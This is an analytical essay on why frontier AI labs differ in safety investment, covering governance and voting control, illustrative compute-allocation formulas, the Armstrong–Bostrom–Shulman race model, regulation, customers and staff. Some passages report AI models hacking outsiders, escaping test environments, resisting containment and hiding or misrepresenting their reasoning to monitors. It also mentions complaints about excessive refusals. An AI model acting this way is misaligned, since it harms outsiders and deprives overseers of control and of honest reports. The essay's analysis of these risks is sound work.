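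Amodei gave his fullest reply to such criticism on 21 October, five days before the filing. Calvin had listed nine departures from Anthropic's ideals, including its spending on computing power, the new scaling policy and a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state safety laws. He also cited a letter to Congress, later withdrawn, that blamed a misconfiguration for incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the letter and the bill better. He called the computing deals ordinary business and responded with nine other decisions, which he said had cost the company commercially and "far outweigh" Calvin's list.

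In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that Anthropic had given up a good deal through the decisions, but thought other considerations had forced several of them. After reading Amodei's November essay, he repeated in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that means giving something up, and sometimes doesn't.

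### Does safety also sell?

If business customers pay for safety, Anthropic's spending on it reflects commercial interest as well as belief. Amodei accepts that people could find an ulterior motive for each of his nine decisions. The business reasons below are guesses, but none is far-fetched.

| Decision on Amodei's list | Does it make Anthropic's own models safer? | Possible business reason |
|---|---|---|
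| Holding back Mythos-class models until June | Yes | A hacking scandal would frighten customers |
| Strict biological safeguards | Yes | Less legal risk |
| Long published reports on its models | Indirectly | They reassure large buyers |
| Refusing the Pentagon's terms | Only by limiting their use | Consumers approved |
| Refusing customers under Chinese control | Only by limiting their use | Competitors find its models harder to copy |
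| Backing California's AI safety law | No, it sets rules for every large lab | Rivals must match what it already does |
| Backing export controls | No | They hold back Chinese competitors |
| An essay on AI policy | No | Publicity |
| A 5% stock contribution to a public benefit fund | No | Goodwill |

Only the Mythos delay and the biological safeguards are clearly safety investments, and both lost Anthropic business. Amodei said that biologists joke about the safeguards, and that rivals sometimes use their strictness as a selling point against Anthropic.

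The argument that safety helps Anthropic commercially rests mainly on who buys Claude. Rolfes estimated that about 80% of Anthropic's business was with companies, and Fried reports that nearly 2,000 customers pay it at least $1 million a year. A bank or hospital that gives an AI agent access to its records has an obvious reason to prefer a careful supplier. Amodei also says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says other companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the idea but notes that applicants who want to fit in may name a safety practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

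Customers don't seem to pay for every kind of safety, though. Anthropic removed its pause pledge in February, and its third-quarter revenue exceeded its revenue in the whole first half. Mowshowitz attributed that quarter's slower growth mainly to the quality of its models relative to competitors'. Mistral also sells mainly to companies and governments but came last in the Future of Life Institute's grades, so business customers aren't enough to make a lab invest in safety. Companies probably pay for models that protect their data and follow instructions, and give little thought to how the lab would control a much more capable model.

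Thompson offers a subtler commercial explanation, that the founders' belief is sincere and also good for business. Thompson argues that because Anthropic's leaders are sure of their commitment to safety, they feel entitled to compete aggressively and even to defy the government. A company that doubted its own motives might hesitate to release a model like Fable. If Thompson is right, it is often pointless to ask whether Anthropic acts from belief or commercial interest, because both lead to the same choice.

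The two motives lead to different decisions when caution loses money and customers can't see the benefit. Delaying a training run is one example, since nobody outside the lab would have known if Anthropic had begun on time. Enforcing its own rules on paying customers is another. Anthropic disclosed that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who were breaking its policies or terms of service, Fried reported. That share is roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, and some outside experts think much of it came from competitors copying Anthropic's models. Some of these customers may be hard to identify in time, but a lab that cut them off as soon as it found them would give up more money than the Pentagon contract was worth.

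## How do beliefs and funding work together?

The terms on which a lab raised its money determine whose beliefs about safety guide its decisions, and its spare money and chips limit how much those people can devote to safety. Zuckerberg and Anthropic's founders can act on their beliefs because their investors accepted terms that prevent outsiders from outvoting them. Their labs treat safety differently partly because those beliefs differ.

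When leaders have secure control of a lab, their beliefs matter so much only because funders gave up the power to overrule them. A comparison that includes only such labs will hide the role of funding and make beliefs look like the main cause of safety investment.

### Who has the final say at each lab?

| Lab | Who can overrule or replace its managers | What could undo that |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's AI lab | Mark Zuckerberg, with more than half of Meta's votes | He sells or gives away many of his extra-vote shares |
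| Google DeepMind | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with about half of the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent | They sell, or disagree with each other |
| xAI | Elon Musk, through SpaceX shares with extra votes | He sells many of those shares |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, which appoints and removes every director | Regulators agree to new terms, or staff and funders refuse to accept its decisions |
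| Anthropic | The founders, with 50.1% of votes on most matters, and a trust that elects four of seven directors | Most founders leave; founders and employees together overrule the trust |

Zuckerberg's share of Meta's votes is much larger than his share of the company. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* lists him and Evan Spiegel of Snap as founders with such extra voting rights. Other shareholders have repeatedly proposed giving every Meta share one vote, but Zuckerberg has enough votes to defeat these proposals.

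Page and Brin, Google's co-founders, have enough votes to replace Alphabet's board, which could replace Sundar Pichai, who could replace Demis Hassabis. Hassabis has no comparable voting power, so his beliefs shape Google DeepMind's research only as long as the people above him allow it. Neither Page nor Brin signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, so counting them as the lab's leaders would weaken the link between beliefs and safety grades as much as counting Pichai did.

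At xAI, the SpaceX listing brought in public shareholders but left Musk in control. No separate body with a safety mission chooses SpaceX's directors.

Sam Altman doesn't have a controlling vote at OpenAI, and the Foundation's right to replace directors is the strongest formal check on any chief executive in the table. That check may not be permanent. One critic told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general who approved the structure to modify it if the structure made a share sale difficult. Legal control also has practical limits. OpenAI's board had it in 2023, but an employee revolt and pressure from investors brought Altman back after the board fired him (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

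### Anthropic's founders and its trust

Anthropic separates votes from ownership more completely than Meta does. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, a company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on almost everything shareholders decide, but no right to profits. Each founder also owns about 240 million ordinary shares, together roughly a tenth of Anthropic. They have pledged to give away 80% of their stock, and could give away 98% without losing their say over the special share. Selling more stock to the public doesn't reduce the 50.1%, according to Popular AI (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*.

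Going public gave the founders more formal control than they had when Anthropic was private. They had no extra votes before, and the new shares were meant to protect them from outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), an analysis of the company's charter, explains that investors used to choose one of the seven directors. The founders' share now decides all three seats that the trust doesn't fill.

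The founders can lose this control in two ways. The special share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven in the holding company. And if no majority of the founders agrees on how to use the share, its votes follow those of public shareholders, so a split over a new director could let those shareholders decide.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects the majority of the board, has no end date. Anthropic says its trustees have no financial interest in the company. The four current trustees are Neil Shah, who runs a health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke; and physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz thinks they make a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees' views on AI risk will matter more once the founders' share lapses, because the trust will then be the most powerful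 body at Anthropic.

The trust's current power is less clear. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes it as able to stop company decisions. But according to Popular AI, the listing documents give trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. Both descriptions can be right, because the directors the trust elects can vote down a decision even though the trustees can't.

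The trust can lose that majority when a seat is empty. One of its four directors resigned in May 2026, and the trust still hadn't named a replacement in early October, loops noted. That left its appointees with three votes out of six, and Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie. The trust could have restored its majority at any time by filling the seat.

By Mowshowitz's reading of the listing documents, Anthropic's founders and employees can overrule the trust if they vote together. Before the listing, Fortune reported that a supermajority of investors could end the arrangement, and loops concluded that any such mechanism had to be in the trust's own agreement, which wasn't public. If Mowshowitz is right, staff would have the deciding vote in a serious dispute between the founders and the trust. Staff who joined because of the safety mission might side with the trust, but if the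 trust wanted to stop a profitable model, those whose wealth is in Anthropic stock would have a reason not to.

### An illustrative formula

A simple formula shows how control and slack combine with beliefs. The formula and its numbers are invented for illustration and don't estimate any real lab's behaviour. A lab gives safety the smaller of these two shares of its computing power:

- c, the most it can spare while still keeping up with competitors
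- w × b + (1 − w) × f

Here b is the share the leader wants to give safety, f is the share the funders want, and c is the ceiling set by slack. The leader's control, w, ranges from 0 (the funders decide everything) to 1 (the leader does) and is roughly what management researchers call managerial discretion.

Suppose that in each of two labs, the leader wants to spend 10% on safety, the funders want 2%, and the lab could spare 15%. In the first lab, the leader has most of the control, with w at 0.9, so safety gets 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 2% = 9.2%. In the second, w is only 0.2, so safety gets 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%. The leaders' beliefs are the same, so the difference comes from the funding terms.

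| Leader wants | Funders want | Leader's control (w) | Ceiling | Safety gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 0.9 | 15% | 9.2% |
| 1% | 2% | 0.9 | 15% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 2% | 0.2 | 15% | 3.6% |
| 1% | 2% | 0.2 | 15% | 1.8% |
| 10% | 2% | 0.9 | 3% | 3% |
| 5% | 2% | 0.9 | 3% | 3% |
| 1% | 5% | 0.9 | 15% | 1.4% |
| 1% | 5% | 0.2 | 15% | 4.2% |

Beliefs look decisive when leaders have secure control and plenty of slack. At such a lab, replacing a worried leader with a sceptical one cuts the safety share from 9.2% to 1.1%. The same change at a funder-controlled lab cuts it only from 3.6% to 1.8%.

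Financial slack looks decisive when a lab can afford to invest only a little in safety. If the limit is 3%, a leader who wants to invest 10% and one who wants to invest 5% both end up at 3%. The lab's safety investment could then rise after a funding round even if no one has changed their mind.

The last two rows show what happens when the leader cares less about safety than the funders do. Funders might want 5% to go to safety because they would pay for lawsuits after an accident. Safety gets 4.2% if the funders have most of the control, but only 1.4% if the leader can't be outvoted. The votes that let Anthropic's founders protect long-term research from impatient shareholders would also let Musk refuse shareholders who wanted xAI to hire a safety team. Founder control makes a lab's safety investment depend more on the founder's judgement, so it helps only if that judgement is good.

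### Trading control for money

A leader who wants more safety work might sensibly give up some control to get more money. In the fifth row, the leader wants 10% for safety but the lab can spare only 3%. If the lab raises a large round that lifts the ceiling to 12% and reduces the leader's control from 0.9 to 0.4, safety gets 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 2% = 5.2%, up from 3%. But if further rounds cut the leader's control to 0.1, safety gets 2.8%, less than the original 3%.

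This gives some support to Amodei's argument that raising capital is part of Anthropic's safety plan, but the gain depends on the new money creating slack. If every competitor raises as much and spends it on larger models, the ceiling stays low and the leader has given up control without gaining room to spend more on safety.

Labs that investors are eager to fund may not have to make this trade. Zinner describes how Google bought about $10 billion of stock in Anthropic's listing, which reduced the conditional financing Google still offered from $20 billion to $10 billion. Anthropic thus exchanged conditional financing for cash, while its founders kept their majority of votes. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value Anthropic's shares less because of its duty to a public purpose. But among US technology companies listed since 1980, those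 with more than one class of stock beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg cites. Founders of the most sought-after companies can probably insist on extra votes, so this doesn't show that founder control improves returns, but it does suggest that investors don't need much compensation to accept it.

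The formula leaves out several things. A founder with 50.1% of the votes usually wins every vote, and a leader's control also varies with the decision. Amodei can move engineers to safety without asking anyone, but he has to pay for contracted chips however many votes he holds. The leader's and funders' wishes also influence each other, as when a chief executive cuts a project before investors complain. A real lab's w would therefore be very hard to measure, and choosing it after seeing the safety budget would be as circular as inferring beliefs from that budget.

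### Where would extra safety computing come from?

The ceiling in the formula depends on what a lab is willing to give up, because safety research uses the same chips as other work. The economist Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that gives 50% of its computing power to capability research (making models more powerful), 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Any extra computing power for safety has to come from customers or capability research.

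In the model, a regulator tries to minimize the chance of losing human control while limiting how much service customers give up. The lab takes 18 months to get from AI that can do a programmer's job to AI that outperforms top human experts. Gan takes the 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the risk figures are assumptions rather than estimates.

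If a lab takes the chips from customers, it releases every new model on schedule, but customers get less computing power. If it takes them from capability research, new models come out later. Safety researchers then have more time to learn before each dangerous ability appears, but people are exposed to each model's risks for longer, and customers wait longer for better models.

Gan assumes that the value of service is proportional to the square root of the chips used to provide it. Cutting customers' share of the chips from 45% to 35.2% therefore reduces the value they receive by 1 − √(35.2 ÷ 45), or about 11.5%. Safety's share rises to 14.8%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 58%.

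Investing in safety early works better. If the lab gives safety 25.8% of its chips at first and later returns to 5%, customers lose the same value overall, but the chance of catastrophe falls to about 52%. Early research protects against all later risk, and customers lose less when models are weak and chips are few. A leader would need secure control to do this, because the largest sacrifice comes first and the benefit is that an accident doesn't happen.

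Moving a percentage point of the lab's chips out of capability research delays the end of the 18 months by only about three days. At the 14.8% safety share, a chip taken from capability research reduces the risk about 25% more than one taken from customers. Whether that is worth the delay depends on what happens to the research chips when the lab finishes. If all of them can go to customers at once, the delay matters more, and it is better to take chips from customers. If customers couldn't use them, it is better to take chips from capability research. The two sources are equally good if the lab would give customers 63.5% of its chips after finishing.

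A lab that already uses much of its computing for capability research loses less time for each percentage point it takes from that research. Gan finds that when the research share is above about 64%, extra safety computing should come from capability research, regardless of how much computing customers could use later. Below about 42%, it should come from the computing that serves customers. Anthropic's listing documents show that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its computing spending in the first half of 2026, down from at most 38% in 2025. The remaining 73% or more is above the 64% threshold, but it includes free users and Anthropic's own use of Claude, so the research share might be lower. OpenAI's research share was about half in 2025, which is between the two thresholds.

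These thresholds depend heavily on how quickly extra service loses value to customers, which nobody knows well. If value rises with the fourth root of chips instead of the square root, taking chips from capability research sacrifices less value than taking them from customers, even when customers could use every chip. Each further chip a lab takes from customers deprives them of more value than the last, so a very large safety programme should draw on capability research as well.

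### Which source could each lab use?

Gan's hypothetical lab has no interests of its own and does what the regulator asks. Real labs need money, and the source that costs society least may be the hardest for their funders to accept.

An independent lab loses income at once if it diverts chips from paying customers, and Anthropic needs that income to meet its computing commitments. Slowing capability research costs little this quarter but puts later sales at risk, which worries investors who bought shares for growth. Leaders with secure voting control can probably accept that risk more easily, because shareholders can complain about slower growth but can't remove them. Missing a payment to a supplier would be a problem no matter how many votes the founders had.

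In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic responded to safety concerns by delaying training, which fits this reasoning. But delaying a training run doesn't necessarily increase the share of computing that goes to safety, because a lab could use the freed chips to serve customers, and neither company appears to have published how it used them.

A parent-funded lab could more easily move chips from serving customers to safety research. Google's advertising profits could cover lost Gemini sales, though the managers who sell Gemini would object, and Hassabis would need Pichai's support. Meta gives its AI assistant to most people free, so serving them fewer or slower answers would cost it little direct revenue. Shareholders couldn't stop Zuckerberg from slowing capability research, but he has spent billions on catching up and would have to believe the delay was worth it.

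xAI has a source that Gan's model doesn't include, because SpaceX rents computing capacity to competitors. Musk could take some of it back for safety research without slowing Grok's next version or giving its users less. SpaceX would lose the rent, and its other shareholders couldn't outvote him if they objected.

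## Do competition, law, customers and staff matter more than either?

Competition, law, customers and staff put pressure on every lab, whoever runs or funds it, and comparisons between labs can easily miss their effect. Suppose one lab gives safety 10% of its computing power and another gives 4%, and then a price war makes both halve their share. The gap would still match their leaders' beliefs, but those beliefs would not explain why both shares fell. The cause of the industry's overall level of safety investment can therefore differ from the cause of the gaps between labs.

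### Competition

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how a race can reduce safety even when every competitor fears disaster. In the model, n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

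Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the teams' enmity. If e = 0, they don't mind who wins, and if e = 1, they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All n teams choose the same safety level s, so each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/µ. But the team also takes an extra risk of ε in the 1/n of cases it would have won anyway, for an expected loss of ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at s = µ/(en), or at complete safety if µ/(en) is more than 1.

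With µ and e both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2. The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster when µ is 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

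More competitors, more enmity and more information about capabilities all make these races more dangerous. Real labs publish benchmark results, so the last column is probably closest to their situation. In that column, the leading team's safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by e, so a larger lead allows more caution. Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos models, which gave up much of a several-month lead, looks a lot like this.

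The race can also produce differences between labs. When teams know only their own capability, weaker ones take fewer precautions, because cutting corners is their best chance of winning. That fits xAI and the fact that the three highest safety scores went to labs at or near the frontier. Beliefs still matter, because enmity is largely a belief about rivals. A founder convinced that nobody else can be trusted with powerful AI has high enmity and will accept more risk to win. The model leaves out customers who pay for safety and assumes that one team wins everything.

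The retreat from pause pledges is the best evidence that competition affects all the leading labs. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their pledges, which its reviewers called a "moving goalpost". The four labs differ in funding and in their leaders' beliefs, so neither factor can explain a change they all made, but competition can. Some of the new pledges explicitly depend on what competitors do.

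But a pause pledge costs a lab nothing while its models are far from the danger threshold, and by 2026 several labs had reached one. The labs may all have found at about the same time that keeping their promises would soon be expensive. Competition is part of what makes a pause expensive, so the two explanations overlap, but a lab with no close rival would also have lost sales by pausing.

One lab's restraint may also have little effect. Hours after the Pentagon cut off Anthropic for refusing its terms, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics thought its agreement left broad room for surveillance.

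Competition is hard to separate from funding. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years. Frontier labs have to outpace rivals to earn a profit on that money. Investors might tolerate a slower lab if it had no rivals, but investors also fund those rivals, which makes them more threatening.

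### Law

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws for large frontier developers (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026; Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The European Union has a code of practice that companies can sign to show that they comply with its AI Act.

| Rules | Start | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
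| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |
| EU code of practice, safety chapter | Published July 2025 | Keep a safety framework, assess the most capable models for large-scale risks, report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office |

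These rules mainly require a lab to write down what it will do and tell the authorities when something goes wrong, which a company can do with a small team and good lawyers. None of them requires a lab to give a set number of researchers or chips to safety.

The grades suggest that law raises the minimum standard without determining how labs rank. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind held the top three places both before and after California's law took effect. Below them, Meta rose and xAI fell, although the same law applied to both. Yet both did relatively well on safety frameworks, the one thing the law demands. Meta's C- for its framework was its best grade in any domain, and xAI's D equalled its best. Five labs published or updated frameworks as deadlines approached, but reviewers thought these had "weak teeth", since they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or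 clear decision-making authority.

Europe's best-known lab, Mistral, has ranked poorly despite Europe's rules. It agreed to sign the EU code in July 2025, when Meta publicly refused, but a year later Mistral came last in the rankings and Meta came fourth. This is a weak test, because the evidence for those grades stopped in June 2026, two months before fines under the AI Act were due to begin for developers of general-purpose models. Regulation doesn't fully explain the Chinese labs' ratings either. The reviewers thought those ratings mostly reflected China's regulatory environment, but DeepSeek scored well below Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

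Law could even weaken the strongest safety commitments, because labs have a reason to keep ambitious promises out of frameworks that regulators can enforce, as OpenAI did with its promise to stop developing critical models. Illinois's audits might reveal that a lab isn't following its framework, but auditors can't fault a lab for failing to do something it never promised.

Leaders' beliefs can also affect laws. Anthropic backed SB 53, which required its large competitors to publish safety frameworks, as Anthropic already did. Worried leaders at one lab can thus raise the minimum safety requirements at labs whose leaders aren't worried. Comparing the labs with each other would miss this effect.

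### Customers

Business customers may not need the developer to do all the safety work. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, an Axios article, reports that Mistral, which releases its models' weights, says its customers can build in whatever safety controls they need. That is reasonable for a bank adding filters to a chatbot, but it doesn't work for dangers that reach beyond the customer, since someone else can download the same weights and use them without any controls.

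Customers can also push for less caution. In September 2026 Anthropic updated its Fable and Mythos models partly in response to complaints about cost, data sharing and excessive refusals, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Labs also risk losing customers to open-weight models, which can be cheaper and which some buyers consider safer.

Consumers seldom compare labs' safety records before using a chatbot, so they put pressure on labs mostly through lawsuits and press coverage. Families have sued companies including OpenAI and Google for wrongful death, alleging that chatbots encouraged people to harm themselves. A lab with hundreds of millions of consumers has a strong reason to pay for crisis detection and protections for children, while a lab that sells mainly to companies has more reason to protect documents and stop agents from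 deleting files.

The kind of customer a lab has probably affects which safety work it does more than how much. Anthropic and Mistral both sell mainly to businesses, but they got a B- and an F for Current Harms, the domain closest to what customers experience. No lab scored above a D+ for existential safety, which neither businesses nor consumers pay for. Even Anthropic, whose leaders are the most worried, got a poor grade there, and its lead over Mistral was only 1.3 points, compared with about 2.3 overall.

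### Staff

Top AI researchers have unusual power over their employers because they are scarce, and labs have offered some of them pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026), an OpenAI investor says that chief executives must prioritise safety and accept regulation to keep them.

The best public record of what staff think is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that employees of several labs published in July. They asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. They also wrote that every company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, which is the race model's main point.

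A list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied in *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July has 1,134 signatories, 18 of whom worked outside the four largest employers. The software developer Simon Willison put the total at 1,324 by 2 August.

| Employer | Signatories, 28 July | AI staff at which the rate would be 13% | Position of leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 4,000 | Chief executive signed; company endorsed it |
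| OpenAI | 330 | 2,500 | Chief scientist signed; company endorsed it |
| Google | 191 | 1,400 | DeepMind's chief strategy officer signed |
| Meta | 62 | 470 | Chief scientist signed; Zuckerberg published his opposition |

The third column avoids the need to know exactly how many AI staff each company has. If Anthropic had 4,000 employees, 13% of them signed. To match that rate, OpenAI would need to have only about 2,500 staff, and Google and Meta would need far fewer AI staff than they almost certainly have. Company size is therefore unlikely to explain Anthropic's lead. Rates based on the whole workforce are misleadingly low for Google and Meta, at about one employee in a thousand, because most of their employees never work on AI.

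The order of the four companies matches their safety grades, but that doesn't show that staff cause safety investment. Anthropic's leaders founded it over safety and attracted recruits who agreed with them. Signing was also easier where the company approved. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), so employees who signed there were hardly defying the company. Meta employees were signing a statement that their controlling shareholder had publicly opposed the same day, according to the Chinese site Huxiu. The Institute's reviewers also criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Some Meta staff may have agreed with the statement but not signed it, although the organisers accepted anonymous signatures.

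Staff don't simply copy their leaders. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed despite Zuckerberg. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s*, report that OpenAI employees' political donations went towards the side Anthropic favoured rather than their boss's. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, credits employees with the reversal.

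Most of these victories concern politics, and it's much harder to find a case where staff pressure led a lab to move chips to safety work. Employees told Curi they had helped push OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with states on it. The company said its positions follow from what it sees in its own technology, and other sources pointed to the political backlash against AI. OpenAI also fired three employees in October for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. In February, more than 200 Google and OpenAI employees had backed Anthropic's limits on military use (Axios, *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, 2026), but OpenAI made its Pentagon deal anyway.

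### One shock, different responses

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is nearly a test of how labs respond to the same event. A source told Axios that it started a wider change in how the labs thought about scaling safely (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). Anthropic and Meta had reported similar escapes from their own test environments. If the shock raised safety investment everywhere, we could learn little about any one leader from the size of the increase.

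The labs responded differently, however, and in the opposite way to what their reputations would suggest. In August OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model, while Anthropic said that it didn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI had just had the worst accident and had more to prove, so the delay is poor evidence that its leaders had become more worried than Anthropic's. Ranking the two labs on August alone would probably have reversed the order suggested by their longer records.

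*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports, based on more than two dozen sources, that by November staff at both companies were alarmed by unreleased models that were hard or impossible to contain in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed that anyone could release these models safely. Some of the models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. Employees feared that executives would put profit first, and several thought their leaders no longer understood how serious the risks were.

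Staff at two labs with different leaders and investors had the same fear, so it more likely came from what they saw in the models than from either company's culture. The fear also seems to have come before both companies delayed training at the end of the month, though the same test results could have persuaded executives without any influence from staff. OpenAI said that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

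When some employees were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Internal use would also remove some of the outside pressure on a lab, because customers can't complain about a model they never use and competitors would find it harder to tell how far ahead the lab was. Regulators would depend more on what the lab chose to report. The lab's own researchers would be best placed to object, but they would have to persuade whoever controls the lab.
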